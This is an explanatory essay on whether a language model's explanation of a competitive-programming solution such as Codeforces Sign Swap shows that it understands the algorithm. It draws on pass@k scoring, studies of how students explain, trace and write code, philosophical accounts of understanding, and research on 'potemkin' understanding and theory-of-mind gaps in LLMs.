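# Does explaining a program's solution show that a language model understands the algorithm?

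## What does it mean to explain a solution, and to understand its algorithm?

A large language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such models can write computer programs and explain in ordinary words how a program works. Readers often take a good explanation as a sign that the model understands the method behind the program. Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) drew this kind of conclusion in *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*, writing that GPT-4 "shows a better understanding of the key idea" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Their main evidence was expert programmers' ratings of the two models' explanations.

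Whether a model's explanation of a solution shows that it understands the algorithm depends on what the explanation contains and what "understanding" means, and people use both words loosely. Much of the research on this question uses competitive programming, in which contestants write programs under a time limit. It suits this research because a computer can test the solutions and experts often write down how they work.

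### Problems, programs and tests

A contest problem is a short text that sets a task, specifies the input and output formats, limits the size of the input and gives an example or two. Contestants send their programs to an automatic judge on a site such as Codeforces. The judge runs each program on hidden tests, which are inputs the contestant does not see. A program that passes all of them within the time and memory limits is a solution program. The examples in the problem text serve as public tests, but a program that passes them may still give wrong answers on other inputs or run too slowly.

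An algorithm is a method for solving every instance of a problem. It is more abstract than a program, because many programs can implement the same algorithm in different languages and with different variable names.

After a contest, experts often publish an editorial, a written and sometimes very short account of how to solve a problem. *Reversible Card Game*, an official editorial by evima on the contest site AtCoder, discusses a game in which Alice flips a card on each turn and Bob then takes one. Suppose Bob decides in advance which way up he wants each card. If an even number of cards lie that way at the start of a turn, Alice's flip makes the number odd, so there is at least one such card for Bob to take. Taking it makes the number even again, so Bob can repeat this until the game ends.

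Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers usually let it try a problem several times. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Li and colleagues, who also call it solve@k, take it from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. Suppose a model has written n programs for a problem and c of them pass. If someone draws k of the n at random, the chance that the draw contains no passing program is C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. So for one problem

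pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

and the score for a whole set of problems is the average. With ten programs of which two pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, while pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The model has not improved between those two figures. It has had more attempts, and the judge has picked out the one that works.

### The Sign Swap problem

Codeforces problem 1670A, which Li and colleagues call Sign Swap, starts with a list of nonzero integers. The only legal move is to pick one positive and one negative number and exchange their signs, so that 3 and −2 become −3 and 2. The task is to decide whether zero or more moves can make every number at least as large as the one before it.

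Lightly tidied, the expert solution in the paper takes four lines of Python:

```
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
h = sum(v < 0 for v in a)
b = [-abs(v) if i < h else abs(v) for i, v in enumerate(a)]
print('yes' if sorted(b) == b else 'no')
```

On the list [3, −2, 4] the program finds one negative number, so h is 1. It then builds a second list, b = [−3, 2, 4], which has the same absolute values in the same places but a minus sign on only the first number. That list is in order, so the program prints "yes". Exchanging the signs of 3 and −2 does produce that list in a single move.

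On [1, −2, 3, −4], h is 2 and b is [−1, −2, 3, 4]. Since −2 comes after the larger −1, the list is out of order and the program prints "no".

A cruder program could try every way of placing the h minus signs. It would be right on every list, but the number of placements to check would grow from six for four numbers with two minus signs to about 138 billion for forty numbers with twenty. Time limits exist to reject such programs, so the contestant has to find the observation that makes the search unnecessary.

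### Four explanations of the same program

The most literal explanation goes line by line. The first line reads the numbers into a list. The second counts the negative ones and stores the count in h. The third makes a new list from the absolute values (the numbers without their signs) and puts a minus sign on the first h of them. The fourth sorts a copy of the new list and prints "yes" if the two match. This explanation is accurate, but someone could write it without having read the problem.

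In one sentence, the program puts all the minus signs at the front, leaves the absolute values where they are, and answers "yes" if the result is in order. This summary still only describes the program, but it is easier to use than the line-by-line version because it gives the purpose of b and leaves out the bookkeeping.

The key idea about the problem is that repeated swaps can move the minus signs to any positions while the sizes stay in place. This idea appears in no line of the code. The program performs no swaps and directly writes the list that a series of swaps could have produced. Hints for learners sometimes consist of little more than an idea of this kind. For a related exercise, Parity Sort, Princeton's *Sorting Problems* points out that positions holding odd numbers will still hold odd numbers after any number of moves, and leaves the reader to compare that with the sorted list.

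The correctness argument has to justify both possible answers. A swap leaves the absolute value at every position unchanged. It also makes one negative number positive and one positive number negative, so the number of negatives stays at h. Every list the swaps can reach therefore has the original absolute values in their original places and exactly h negatives.

The moves can also reach every such list. If the current placement of the h minus signs differs from any given target placement, some position has a minus sign it should not have. Both placements have h minus signs, so some other position lacks one it should have. The numbers at those two positions have opposite signs, so the swap is legal, and it corrects both positions. Repeating this reaches the target in at most h swaps.

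Finally, in a non-decreasing list without zeros, all the negative numbers come before the positive ones, so h negatives fill the first h positions. The only reachable list that fits this pattern is b, so the moves can sort the list if and only if b is in non-decreasing order.

The human explanation that Li and colleagues print beside the problem is much shorter. It states that the signs can move freely and that the negatives must come first. It omits that the sizes and the count never change. A contestant may find that too obvious to write down, but without it the answer "no" is unsupported, because a cleverer series of moves might put [1, −2, 3, −4] in order.

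GPT-3.5's explanation of the same program has a larger gap. It describes the code correctly, both step by step and in one sentence. To justify the program's correctness, it repeats that the program puts the negatives on the left and concludes that swaps can therefore sort the list, but it doesn't explain why swaps could put them there. In their discussion, Li and colleagues fault the model for missing this condition, but their caption to the sample credits it with understanding the key idea. "Understands the key idea" needs a tighter definition if the same researchers can read one short text both ways.

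They separate description, which covers what the program does at any level of detail, from analysis, which covers the choice of algorithm, its running time and the proof that it is correct. This resembles an older distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which sorts questions into what-, how- and why-questions and ranks why-questions as the most demanding. GPT-3.5 describes the Sign Swap solution well, but its analysis is weak.

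### Explaining a program, a plan or one's own answer

All four explanations of Sign Swap started from a finished program. Explaining a finished program is only one of the tasks called explaining, and success at it does not guarantee success at the others.

Someone who explains a given program has both the problem and working code. Li and colleagues describe explaining as problem solving in reverse. A contestant usually goes from a general idea to the code, whereas the explainer reads the code, works out what each part is for and relates the steps back to the problem. The explainer doesn't have to search for a solution, because someone else has already found it. In Sign Swap, for example, the third line of the program makes it nearly obvious that the negatives belong at the front.

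Explaining how to solve a problem before any program exists differs from explaining a finished solution, because the explainer has only the problem statement and must find the idea. If the plan is wrong, a program that follows it will usually fail the hidden tests. But a wrong explanation of why an existing program works can go unnoticed, because the tests check only the program.

A model's explanation of its own finished answer can be right or wrong about the algorithm, and separately right or wrong about how the model arrived at the answer. Suppose a model has seen the Sign Swap program in its training data, reproduces it from memory and then adds the argument about moving signs. The argument is mathematically sound, but it is not a faithful self-explanation because the model didn't use it to produce the program.

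Some writers think the historical standard is the wrong one. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a person who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, not a report of the model's internal activations. People do not report their neural activity either. This is a fair account of ordinary conversation. The historical standard matters less to a programmer who wants the reasons behind a piece of code than to a researcher who wants to know whether the stated idea produced it.

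### What "understanding the algorithm" may mean

Philosophers broadly agree that a person can have a correct explanation without understanding it. A student could learn the Sign Swap proof by heart and still be unable to solve a slightly different version of the problem. Philosophers agree much less about what the student lacks.

On one view, someone understands an algorithm if they can explain it, trace it by hand on a given input, apply it where it fits, adapt it when the problem changes and justify it. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) defend a view of this type for science in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They argue that teachers assess understanding through questions and exercises, without inspecting the mechanisms in a student's head, and that the same standard should apply to machines. They propose measuring degrees of understanding with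 what-questions, why-questions and questions about how things would differ under other circumstances.

For Sign Swap, a what-question would be what h stands for, and a why-question would be why the program can ignore where the minus signs were at the start. A what-if question could allow zeros in the list. The program then wrongly prints "yes" on [0, −1], which is out of order and has no positive number to swap with. Another what-if question could let a move flip the sign of a single number. The number of negatives could then change, so [1, −2, 3, −4] could be sorted by turning it into [1, 2, 3, 4].

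Barman and colleagues place what-if questions at the top of their scale, because an agent may answer some why-questions and still fail at these. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* groups them with how-questions, a step below why-questions. The first ordering looks more useful for language models, because a memorized editorial may contain the reason a solution works but is unlikely to cover every change to the problem that an examiner might invent. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies the same kind of test to artefacts. On this account, understanding an artefact means being able to use it properly for some aim, and examiners can check this by asking what would follow from a change in its design. This version of the test fits programs fairly well, since a program is arguably closer to an artefact than to a scientific theory.

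*Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a fairly precise reason why explanation is special among the abilities. It treats a domain as a set of questions and requires, among other things, an average score above some pass mark, such as 0.7. Nobody can ask all the questions, so an examiner draws a random sample and settles for high confidence. An answer with an explanation gives the examiner more evidence than a bare answer, because in effect it also answers many similar questions the examiner could have asked. For example, the rule "Put the negatives first and check the order" covers every list. But it reduces the number of questions the examiner needs to ask only if whoever states the rule would also follow it on those other lists.

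Krenn and colleagues go further and test understanding by explanation alone. In the test proposed in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), a human or machine teacher explains a theory and its consequences to a student. The machine has scientific understanding if a referee cannot distinguish the quality of its explanations from that of a human's in various contexts. A strong set of editorials would be strong evidence of understanding by this standard, but much weaker evidence by that of Barman and colleagues until the model had also answered their what-if questions.

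Other accounts emphasize seeing why the method works. Someone might know from long practice that moving the negatives to the front gives the right answer, and use the trick confidently, without knowing why swaps can produce that arrangement. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* distinguishes pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something, from explanatory understanding, which involves an explanation, and objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the elements of a whole domain connect. The practised user of the trick has only pragmatic understanding.

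The philosopher Alison Hills is a standard reference on understanding why. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites Hills for the view that understanding brings the ability to give principled explanations and to handle new and counterfactual cases. This sounds close to the abilities view, though philosophers dispute how close. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why, but argues that these are cognitive abilities already found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how. If that is right, a model may understand why an idea works even if it cannot turn the idea into working code, but not if it cannot draw the obvious conclusions from it.

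The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, offers a test for this sort of insight. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) restate the test in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*. They say a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They regard passing as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility. They designed the test for quantitative theories, so applying it to algorithms extends it, but it fits Sign Swap quite naturally. Anyone who has the key idea can see, without running the program, that when a list contains exactly one negative number, the size of the first number doesn't affect the answer. The first number will take the minus sign and come before everything else however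 large it is, so [300, −2, 4] gets the same answer as [3, −2, 4]. On accounts that stress the reason why, the best evidence is a correctness argument that survives questioning, together with quick inferences like this one. A program that passes its tests is weak evidence, since practice alone could have produced it.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as an internal state. An agent understands a domain when it has a mental model of how the domain's parts are related, one that makes the domain easier to predict and so to describe compactly. Explaining is an attempt to pass such a model on to another agent. Principled explanation, accurate prediction, success on hard cases and correct answers to counterfactual questions are all fallible indicators of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann add another, less familiar indicator, patterned error. A programmer who forgot about zeros will fail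 only on lists with zeros, while someone without a model of the problem will fail erratically.

They express the link with compact description in a formula. If L(M) is the length of a model and L(D|M) is the length of the data given the model, then the model compresses the data when L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D). For a table of a million Sign Swap lists with their answers, the "negatives first" rule is short and makes the whole column of answers redundant. But compressing data doesn't guarantee understanding the right thing. A stenographer could shorten Tycho Brahe's records of the planets by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Similarly, a language model may have learned regularities in how algorithms behave or in how people write editorials, and either could help it produce a fluent explanation.

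If understanding is an internal state, evidence from inside the system counts directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 is 13. At first the network memorized its training sums and did badly on all others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined its parameters and found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation of a circle and add the rotations. They also switched off this mechanism and, separately, everything else, to see how much each contributed to the network's performance. Beckmann and Queloz call the result principled understanding, because the network carries out a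 procedure that is correct for a whole class of inputs and no longer depends on stored examples.

This network can output only a number, so it cannot explain anything. It has some understanding of modular addition by Queloz and Beckmann's definition, but it could not take part in Krenn's test. Barman and colleagues would credit it with applying the method and with nothing else on their list. They would also deny that the circle has special status, since they see no reason why different mechanisms could not realize the same understanding. Queloz and Beckmann answer the general point by observing that two agents with identical records can differ in their internal organization, and that the difference shows when they meet a new kind of case. Similarly, a model might recite an editorial for Sign Swap that matches an expert's word for word, and we still could not tell from the text what the model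 would do with a list that contains a zero.

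## Why does a good explanation count as evidence in people, and does that carry over to models?

Teachers ask students to explain things because, in people, a good explanation usually comes with other abilities. Computing teachers have measured how closely these abilities go together in programming. They set exams that ask the same students to explain some short programs, trace others (work out by hand what the program does on a given input) and write their own, and then they compare the marks.

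### "Explain in plain English" questions

An "explain in plain English" question shows the student a short program with uninformative names and asks what it does. Venables, Tan and Lister (2009), in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, used this one, in which a, b and c are whole numbers:

```
c = b;
b = a;
a = c;
```

One student may write that the program copies b into c, then a into b, then c into a. Another may write that it swaps a and b. Venables and colleagues gave the first answer 3 marks out of 4 and the second full marks, though both are true. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, 2008) reminded students on the exam paper that describing the code's purpose would earn more marks than describing each line. Lister, Fidge and Teague (*Further Evidence of a Relationship between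 Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, 2009) told students to say only what someone would use the code for, not how it worked.

This marking scheme comes from the SOLO taxonomy in educational psychology, which grades an answer by how well it connects the parts of a task. A correct line-by-line answer is "multistructural" because it covers the parts separately, and a statement of the code's purpose is "relational" because it connects them. In earlier studies that Lopez and colleagues review, students who gave relational answers did better on the rest of the exam, and academics who took the same question almost always gave the purpose. The questions are harder than they look. Lopez's students averaged only 40%, even though they had seen model answers in lectures. In the Venables study, half of the 32 students scored at the bottom of the scale on the three-line swap, while 18 got full marks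 on a longer program that prints the largest of three numbers.

A statement of purpose doesn't have to include any analysis. A student can write "it sorts the list" without knowing why the method ends with a sorted list or how long it takes. The statement can even be wrong about the program. Pelchen, Mathieson and Lister (2020), in *On the Evidence for a Learning Hierarchy in Data Structures Exams*, accepted "it sorts the vector" as the correct answer for a sorting routine, and 70% of the class gave it. The routine makes passes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. But as printed in the paper, its stopping condition is reversed, and it would not compile because a variable is out of scope. With only the scope error fixed, it would stop after the first pass that swaps anything and turn [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. The exam asked for the intent of the code, so the students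 answered the question properly. But most of them probably recognized a familiar pattern, and a student who had traced the code carefully would have had more trouble.

### How explaining goes with tracing and writing

Lopez and colleagues analysed the exams of 38 students at the end of a first semester of Java. After using an essay question to remove some of the effect of general ability, they found that marks for writing code had a correlation of 0.63 with marks for tracing loops and 0.56 with marks for explaining code. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of marks that the other accounts for. Tracing loops alone accounted for 39% of the variance in writing marks, explaining alone for 31%, and the two together for 46%.

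The study's two better-known figures, 15% and 7%, are what tracing and explaining each add once the other is already in the calculation. Adding tracing to explaining raises the total from 31% to 46%, which is 15 points. Adding explaining to tracing raises it from 39% to 46%, which is 7. The other 24 points are common to both skills. Several later papers, including those by Lister, Venables, Pelchen and their respective colleagues, misreport 15% and 7% as what tracing and explaining account for alone. That reading makes an explanation by itself seem almost useless as a sign of writing skill, and it leaves the jump to 46% unexplained. In fact, explaining predicts writing fairly well, but a tracing test would have predicted much of the same thing.

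Lister and colleagues repeated the study with 146 Python students who had already done well on three easier questions. The students explained four programs and wrote one to find the elements that occur exactly twice in a list. Of those who explained all four programs well, 70% wrote a good solution, compared with 55% of those who explained three well, 33% for two, 27% for one and 20% for none. Overall, 53% of the students wrote a good solution, so learning that a student explained all four programs well should raise a teacher's estimate of the chance that the student wrote a good solution from 53% to 70%. Good explanations are therefore useful evidence, but weaker than the saying "she can explain it, so she understands it" implies.

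In the smaller Venables study, explaining accounted for 49% of the variance in writing, tracing for 50% and both together for 66%. Twelve students traced more than half of the questions correctly and also gave the purpose of both programs, and ten of them did well on writing loops. Of another twelve who traced equally well but missed at least one purpose, only two did well. Among students without full marks on explaining, the explanation mark barely predicted the writing mark (an R² of 0.06). With so few students these results could be chance, but they suggest that students who see what the code is for tend to write code better, and that partial credit for describing lines adds little to the prediction.

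Venables and colleagues warn that their figures depend heavily on the questions asked, and that students who work harder may simply get better at all three skills. They still argue that students loosely learn to trace first, then explain, then write. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, tested that order on more than 600 students in a first programming course. They took four skills (putting jumbled lines in order, tracing, explaining and writing) and fitted all 151 diagrams of which skill might predict which, given that writing comes last. The original order ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the semester's four exams. Similar diagrams were among the best on two exams, but the best diagrams changed from exam to exam.

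Fowler and colleagues concluded that the skills are so tightly correlated that exam marks from a single point in time can't show which one leads to another. Learning to explain might improve writing, practice at writing might improve explaining, or time spent studying might improve both. To find out, someone would have to teach the skills to different groups in different orders.

A teacher who only wants to predict how a student will do can ignore this problem, because a reliable correlation is enough. It matters a great deal to anyone applying the prediction to something other than a student. If students who explain programs well also write them well because the same exercises teach both skills, the correlation is a product of how students learn. A language model learned from finished explanations and finished programs, so there is no obvious reason for it to have the two skills in the same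 proportions as students do.

### Explaining code without being able to trace it

Even among students, the link is looser than an average suggests. Corney and colleagues reported in 2014 that second-year students of data structures (ways of organizing data, such as lists and trees) show the same pattern as beginners. Harrington and Cheng disagreed in 2018. Among their students with a gap between their marks for tracing and writing code, the higher mark was as likely to be for writing as for tracing, so they concluded that the order seen in beginners no longer held at this stage.

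Pelchen and colleagues studied the exams of 278 students. The exam had no code writing, so they compared tracing with explaining. One function, which checked whether the values in a linked list were in descending order, appeared in both a tracing question and an explaining question. Seventy students could trace it but not explain it, while 13 could explain it but not trace it. This fits the usual order, in which students learn to trace before they learn to explain. The result reversed when Pelchen and colleagues paired the same tracing question with a much easier program to explain, one that adds up a list of numbers. In that comparison, 76 students explained correctly but failed the trace, and 25 did the opposite.

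Pelchen and colleagues infer that Harrington and Cheng's result came from a similar mismatch in difficulty. They also note that half of the marks in Harrington and Cheng's "tracing" question were for naming the function and documenting what it does, which is really explaining. Both points are plausible, but accepting them means that the order shows up only with "Goldilocks" questions, which are neither too hard nor too easy for the class. Pelchen and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may call this a tautology.

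Of the 60 students who explained the list-checking function correctly, 13 (22%) then gave a wrong answer about what it does on a list of two numbers. Some of them surely made careless mistakes, and others may have guessed the function's purpose from the shape of the code. Either way, people can explain code correctly and still be wrong about what it does on a particular input.

### Why explaining is hard for people

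People also overrate how well they can explain things until they try. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of this illusion, describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

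One proposed reason, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people who can operate a device may mistake this for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The mistake is easier to make in English because "How does this work?" can be a request for either kind of knowledge. A second proposal, from *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

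These experiments show that people can fail to explain something in writing, often to their own surprise. The experiments measured confidence, so they don't directly show that a person who explains well understands well. But someone who has used zippers for years usually can't explain the causal steps just by being articulate, so a good explanation is some evidence of understanding. A language model has been trained on many explanations of zippers and of most textbook algorithms, so it may be able to give the causal steps without the understanding a person would need.

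### The keystone argument

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a formal argument about when we can trust an exam.

Let X be the set of all strings that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 otherwise. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Checking directly whether a student's f equals f\* would mean going through all of X, which nobody can do.

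What rescues the examiner is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Write F_h for the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when it should have 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Hardly anyone believes that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables unless it mentions a river. So a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the mistakes that people really make. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, a keystone is a minimal set S of strings from X such that

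if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In the Sign Swap problem, for example, the concept is "a list that the moves can sort". Suppose people misunderstand the problem in only two ways. Some think that the numbers themselves can move, so every list is sortable. Others think that nothing useful can move, so only lists already in order count. Then the lists [3, −2, 4] and [1, −2, 3, −4] form a keystone. The first list is sortable and the second is not. People who think the numbers can move get the second list wrong, and people who think nothing useful can move get the first wrong, so anyone who gets both right must have the correct interpretation.

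Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If F_l contains stranger mistakes than people make, handling the two lists correctly no longer shows that the model understands the algorithm. A model might handle both correctly and go wrong on every list with more than twenty numbers. Its interpretation f then agrees with f\* on the whole keystone, but f ≠ f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend, and they call each wrong use of the concept by such a model a potemkin.

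They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A keystone works for models as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l gives the right answer on every question in S. Models could make very odd mistakes and still be testable, provided the mistakes show up on the questions asked. An examiner could then make a keystone work for models by adding questions that expose the odd mistakes. This is practical if those mistakes are few and regular, but if they are neither, no short exam will be enough.

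The argument is compatible with ordinary statistical inference. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. Likewise, if a model explains many contest solutions well, that is sound evidence that it will explain similar solutions well. The doubtful inference is from explaining a program well to doing a different kind of task, such as tracing the program or changing it.

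Even in people, a correct definition may not show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly use a single definition as the keystone, on the ground that we trust people who can define a haiku to know what a haiku is. But haikus are an easy case, and a student can memorize the definition of a harder concept without understanding it. They themselves say we might need to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. They therefore ran a simulation in which a model had to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept. These larger keystones helped only modestly, but the bar for success was high because the model then had to get ten further questions right. Someone who has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

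### Potemkins in the models of 2024 and early 2025

The argument shows that potemkins are possible, but finding out how common they are takes experiments. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models first defined each concept. The researchers themselves graded the definitions and judged 94.2% correct.

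Each model then did three kinds of task for every concept it had defined correctly. In classification, it decided whether an item was an example of the concept. The items included poems from recent competitions, games devised by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts in which psychologists had looked for biases. In generation, it wrote its own example under constraints, such as one about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity". In editing, it changed a given item so that the item became, or stopped being, an example of the concept.

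The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after giving a correct definition. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". They also doubled the rates for two other measures described below, but not for generation and editing.

| Measure | Reported score | Doubled? | Share wrong or inconsistent |
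|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | yes | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | yes | 11% |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | yes | 31% |

So classification has the highest potemkin rate of the three tasks but the fewest wrong answers. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gets the scaling wrong by halving all three columns, so it gives 20% for generation and editing instead of the correct 40%.

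A wrong answer can come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or from having no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether each of its own answers was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. The rates were much lower for two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, at 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

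The last measure needs no human graders. After a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it writes five related questions and answers them. It then grades those answers, along with versions in which it has tried to introduce a subtle error. Any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. In the paper's example, Claude correctly answers a question about second cousins, then writes a new one asking what two people are to each other if their great-grandfathers were brothers. It answers "third cousins", then grades that answer as incorrect. Here the mistake was in the grading, but if the answer had been wrong instead, the same model would still have made a mistake about cousins. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because it misses every wrong answer that the model also grades as correct.

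### How much the potemkin results prove

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with selected failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that don't rhyme, and then agreed that they don't. These examples are striking, but because they were selected, they can't show how often such failures happen. The LessWrong reply's author also regrets the missing baseline, but guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time.

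The guess may well be right for haikus. For code, the closest figure is that 22% of Pelchen's students explained the list-checking function correctly and then got its output wrong. That comes from one multiple-choice question about one program, so it doesn't show that people and models are equally bad. But it points to a weakness in the framework, which treats an interpretation as a fixed function that always gives the same verdict on the same string. People who understand a concept still make slips, and so do models. A single wrong answer after a correct definition might mean that f ≠ f\*, or the model might have slipped even though f = f\*.

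The tasks also test skills other than understanding the concepts. One of the game theory prompts asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses), sometimes with no number repeated in the table. A model can know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to construct such a game. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task it attempted after a correct definition, but got only 18% of its classifications in that domain wrong. For psychological biases, the classification task has this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and edited examples of biases without failing, but disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the Reddit posts. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, and the correct answer was the majority view of three experts.

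The automated measure has a similar weakness, because it still counts a potemkin when a model tries to introduce an error and fails, or when the grader objects to a clumsy explanation of a correct answer. This probably explains why o3-mini scored 0.66 on the automated measure, slightly worse than average, even though it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples. The two procedures can't both be measuring how well a model grasps concepts in general.

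None of the three domains is programming. Game theory is the closest, since it has exact definitions and answers that a computer can check. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, compared with 41% for the biases. It still failed about half of the game theory editing tasks, so reasoning at length had not removed the gap between defining a concept and using it. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates. Good explanations alone can't establish that a new model uses concepts correctly, so someone still has to test that too.

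### Missing ability or unused ability

A model that explains an idea but then fails to use it may lack the ability to use it, or may have that ability but not apply it in that setting. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart for theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe and want. Its explicit form is recognizing a belief, and its applied form is using that belief to predict or judge what someone does.

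One of their four test sets, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some piece of information. For instance, a shopper can't see that a grocery item has a defect. The model then answers three questions about whether the character is aware of the problem, what the character will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the questions about behaviour.

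Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama scored 28.9%, so it was doing something systematic. Saxena and colleagues list a common failure in which models predict a character's actions from the facts of the world instead of from what the character knows. A model that does this will state that the shopper doesn't know the food is spoiled, then predict that the shopper will put it back. In the terms of the keystone argument, this is a regular mistake, and an examiner could write questions to catch it.

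Saxena and colleagues then tried several kinds of help. A reminder about the character's state of mind raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it a related question with the answer gave 66.0%, and combining a reminder with a small, temporary adjustment of the model's parameters, trained on such an answered question, gave 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the model, which supports the view that the standard test had understated what the model could do. But the test was a two-way choice, so the reminder only moved the score from well below the 50% expected from guessing to modestly above it.

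The answered question that improved Llama's predictions of behaviour also lowered its score on judging behaviour, from 26.2% to 14.0%. Because an answered question may give away something about the next one, Saxena and colleagues don't claim that the improvement proves the knowledge was already in the model. When they gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B examples from unrelated kinds of story, its judgement score rose from 3.1% without help to 42.2%, but the model might only have picked up which sort of answer tends to be correct.

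Another test set, DynToM, follows characters whose beliefs and feelings change over several scenes. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states, but on questions with seven or eight answer choices, Qwen-2.5-7B still got only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and gpt-oss 14.5%. The models couldn't combine the facts they were given, at least with that prompt. This looks more like missing ability than the SimpleToM result does, though Saxena and colleagues leave the question open because another kind of help might have worked.

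All three models are small, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the gap persists in the largest ones. But its method is fairly easy to apply to algorithms. If a model explains the key idea of Sign Swap and then fails on a modified version, an examiner can add the model's explanation to the prompt and ask again. Success would suggest that the explanation contained a usable idea that the model hadn't applied the first time. A second failure would be harder to interpret, because the explanation might have left out something the new version needs.

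## Can a model explain a solution that it could not find?

In 2023, language models could to a large extent explain solutions that they could not find. GPT-4 outperformed fewer than 5% of human competitors in simulated Codeforces contests, and GPT-3.5 solved only about one test problem in sixteen, even with ten attempts at each. Given a program that solved such a problem, both models could still describe it well, but they were much less reliable at explaining why it worked.

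### How the programs' authors rated the explanations

Li and colleagues gave each model a contest problem with a correct human program and asked for four items of description and three of analysis. The description consisted of a summary of the problem, a step-by-step description of the program, a more connected explanation of it and a one-sentence version. The analysis consisted of the name of the algorithm, the running time and a proof of correctness. They asked for the detailed steps before the one-sentence version and the proof because they hoped that a model would understand the solution better after writing out the details.

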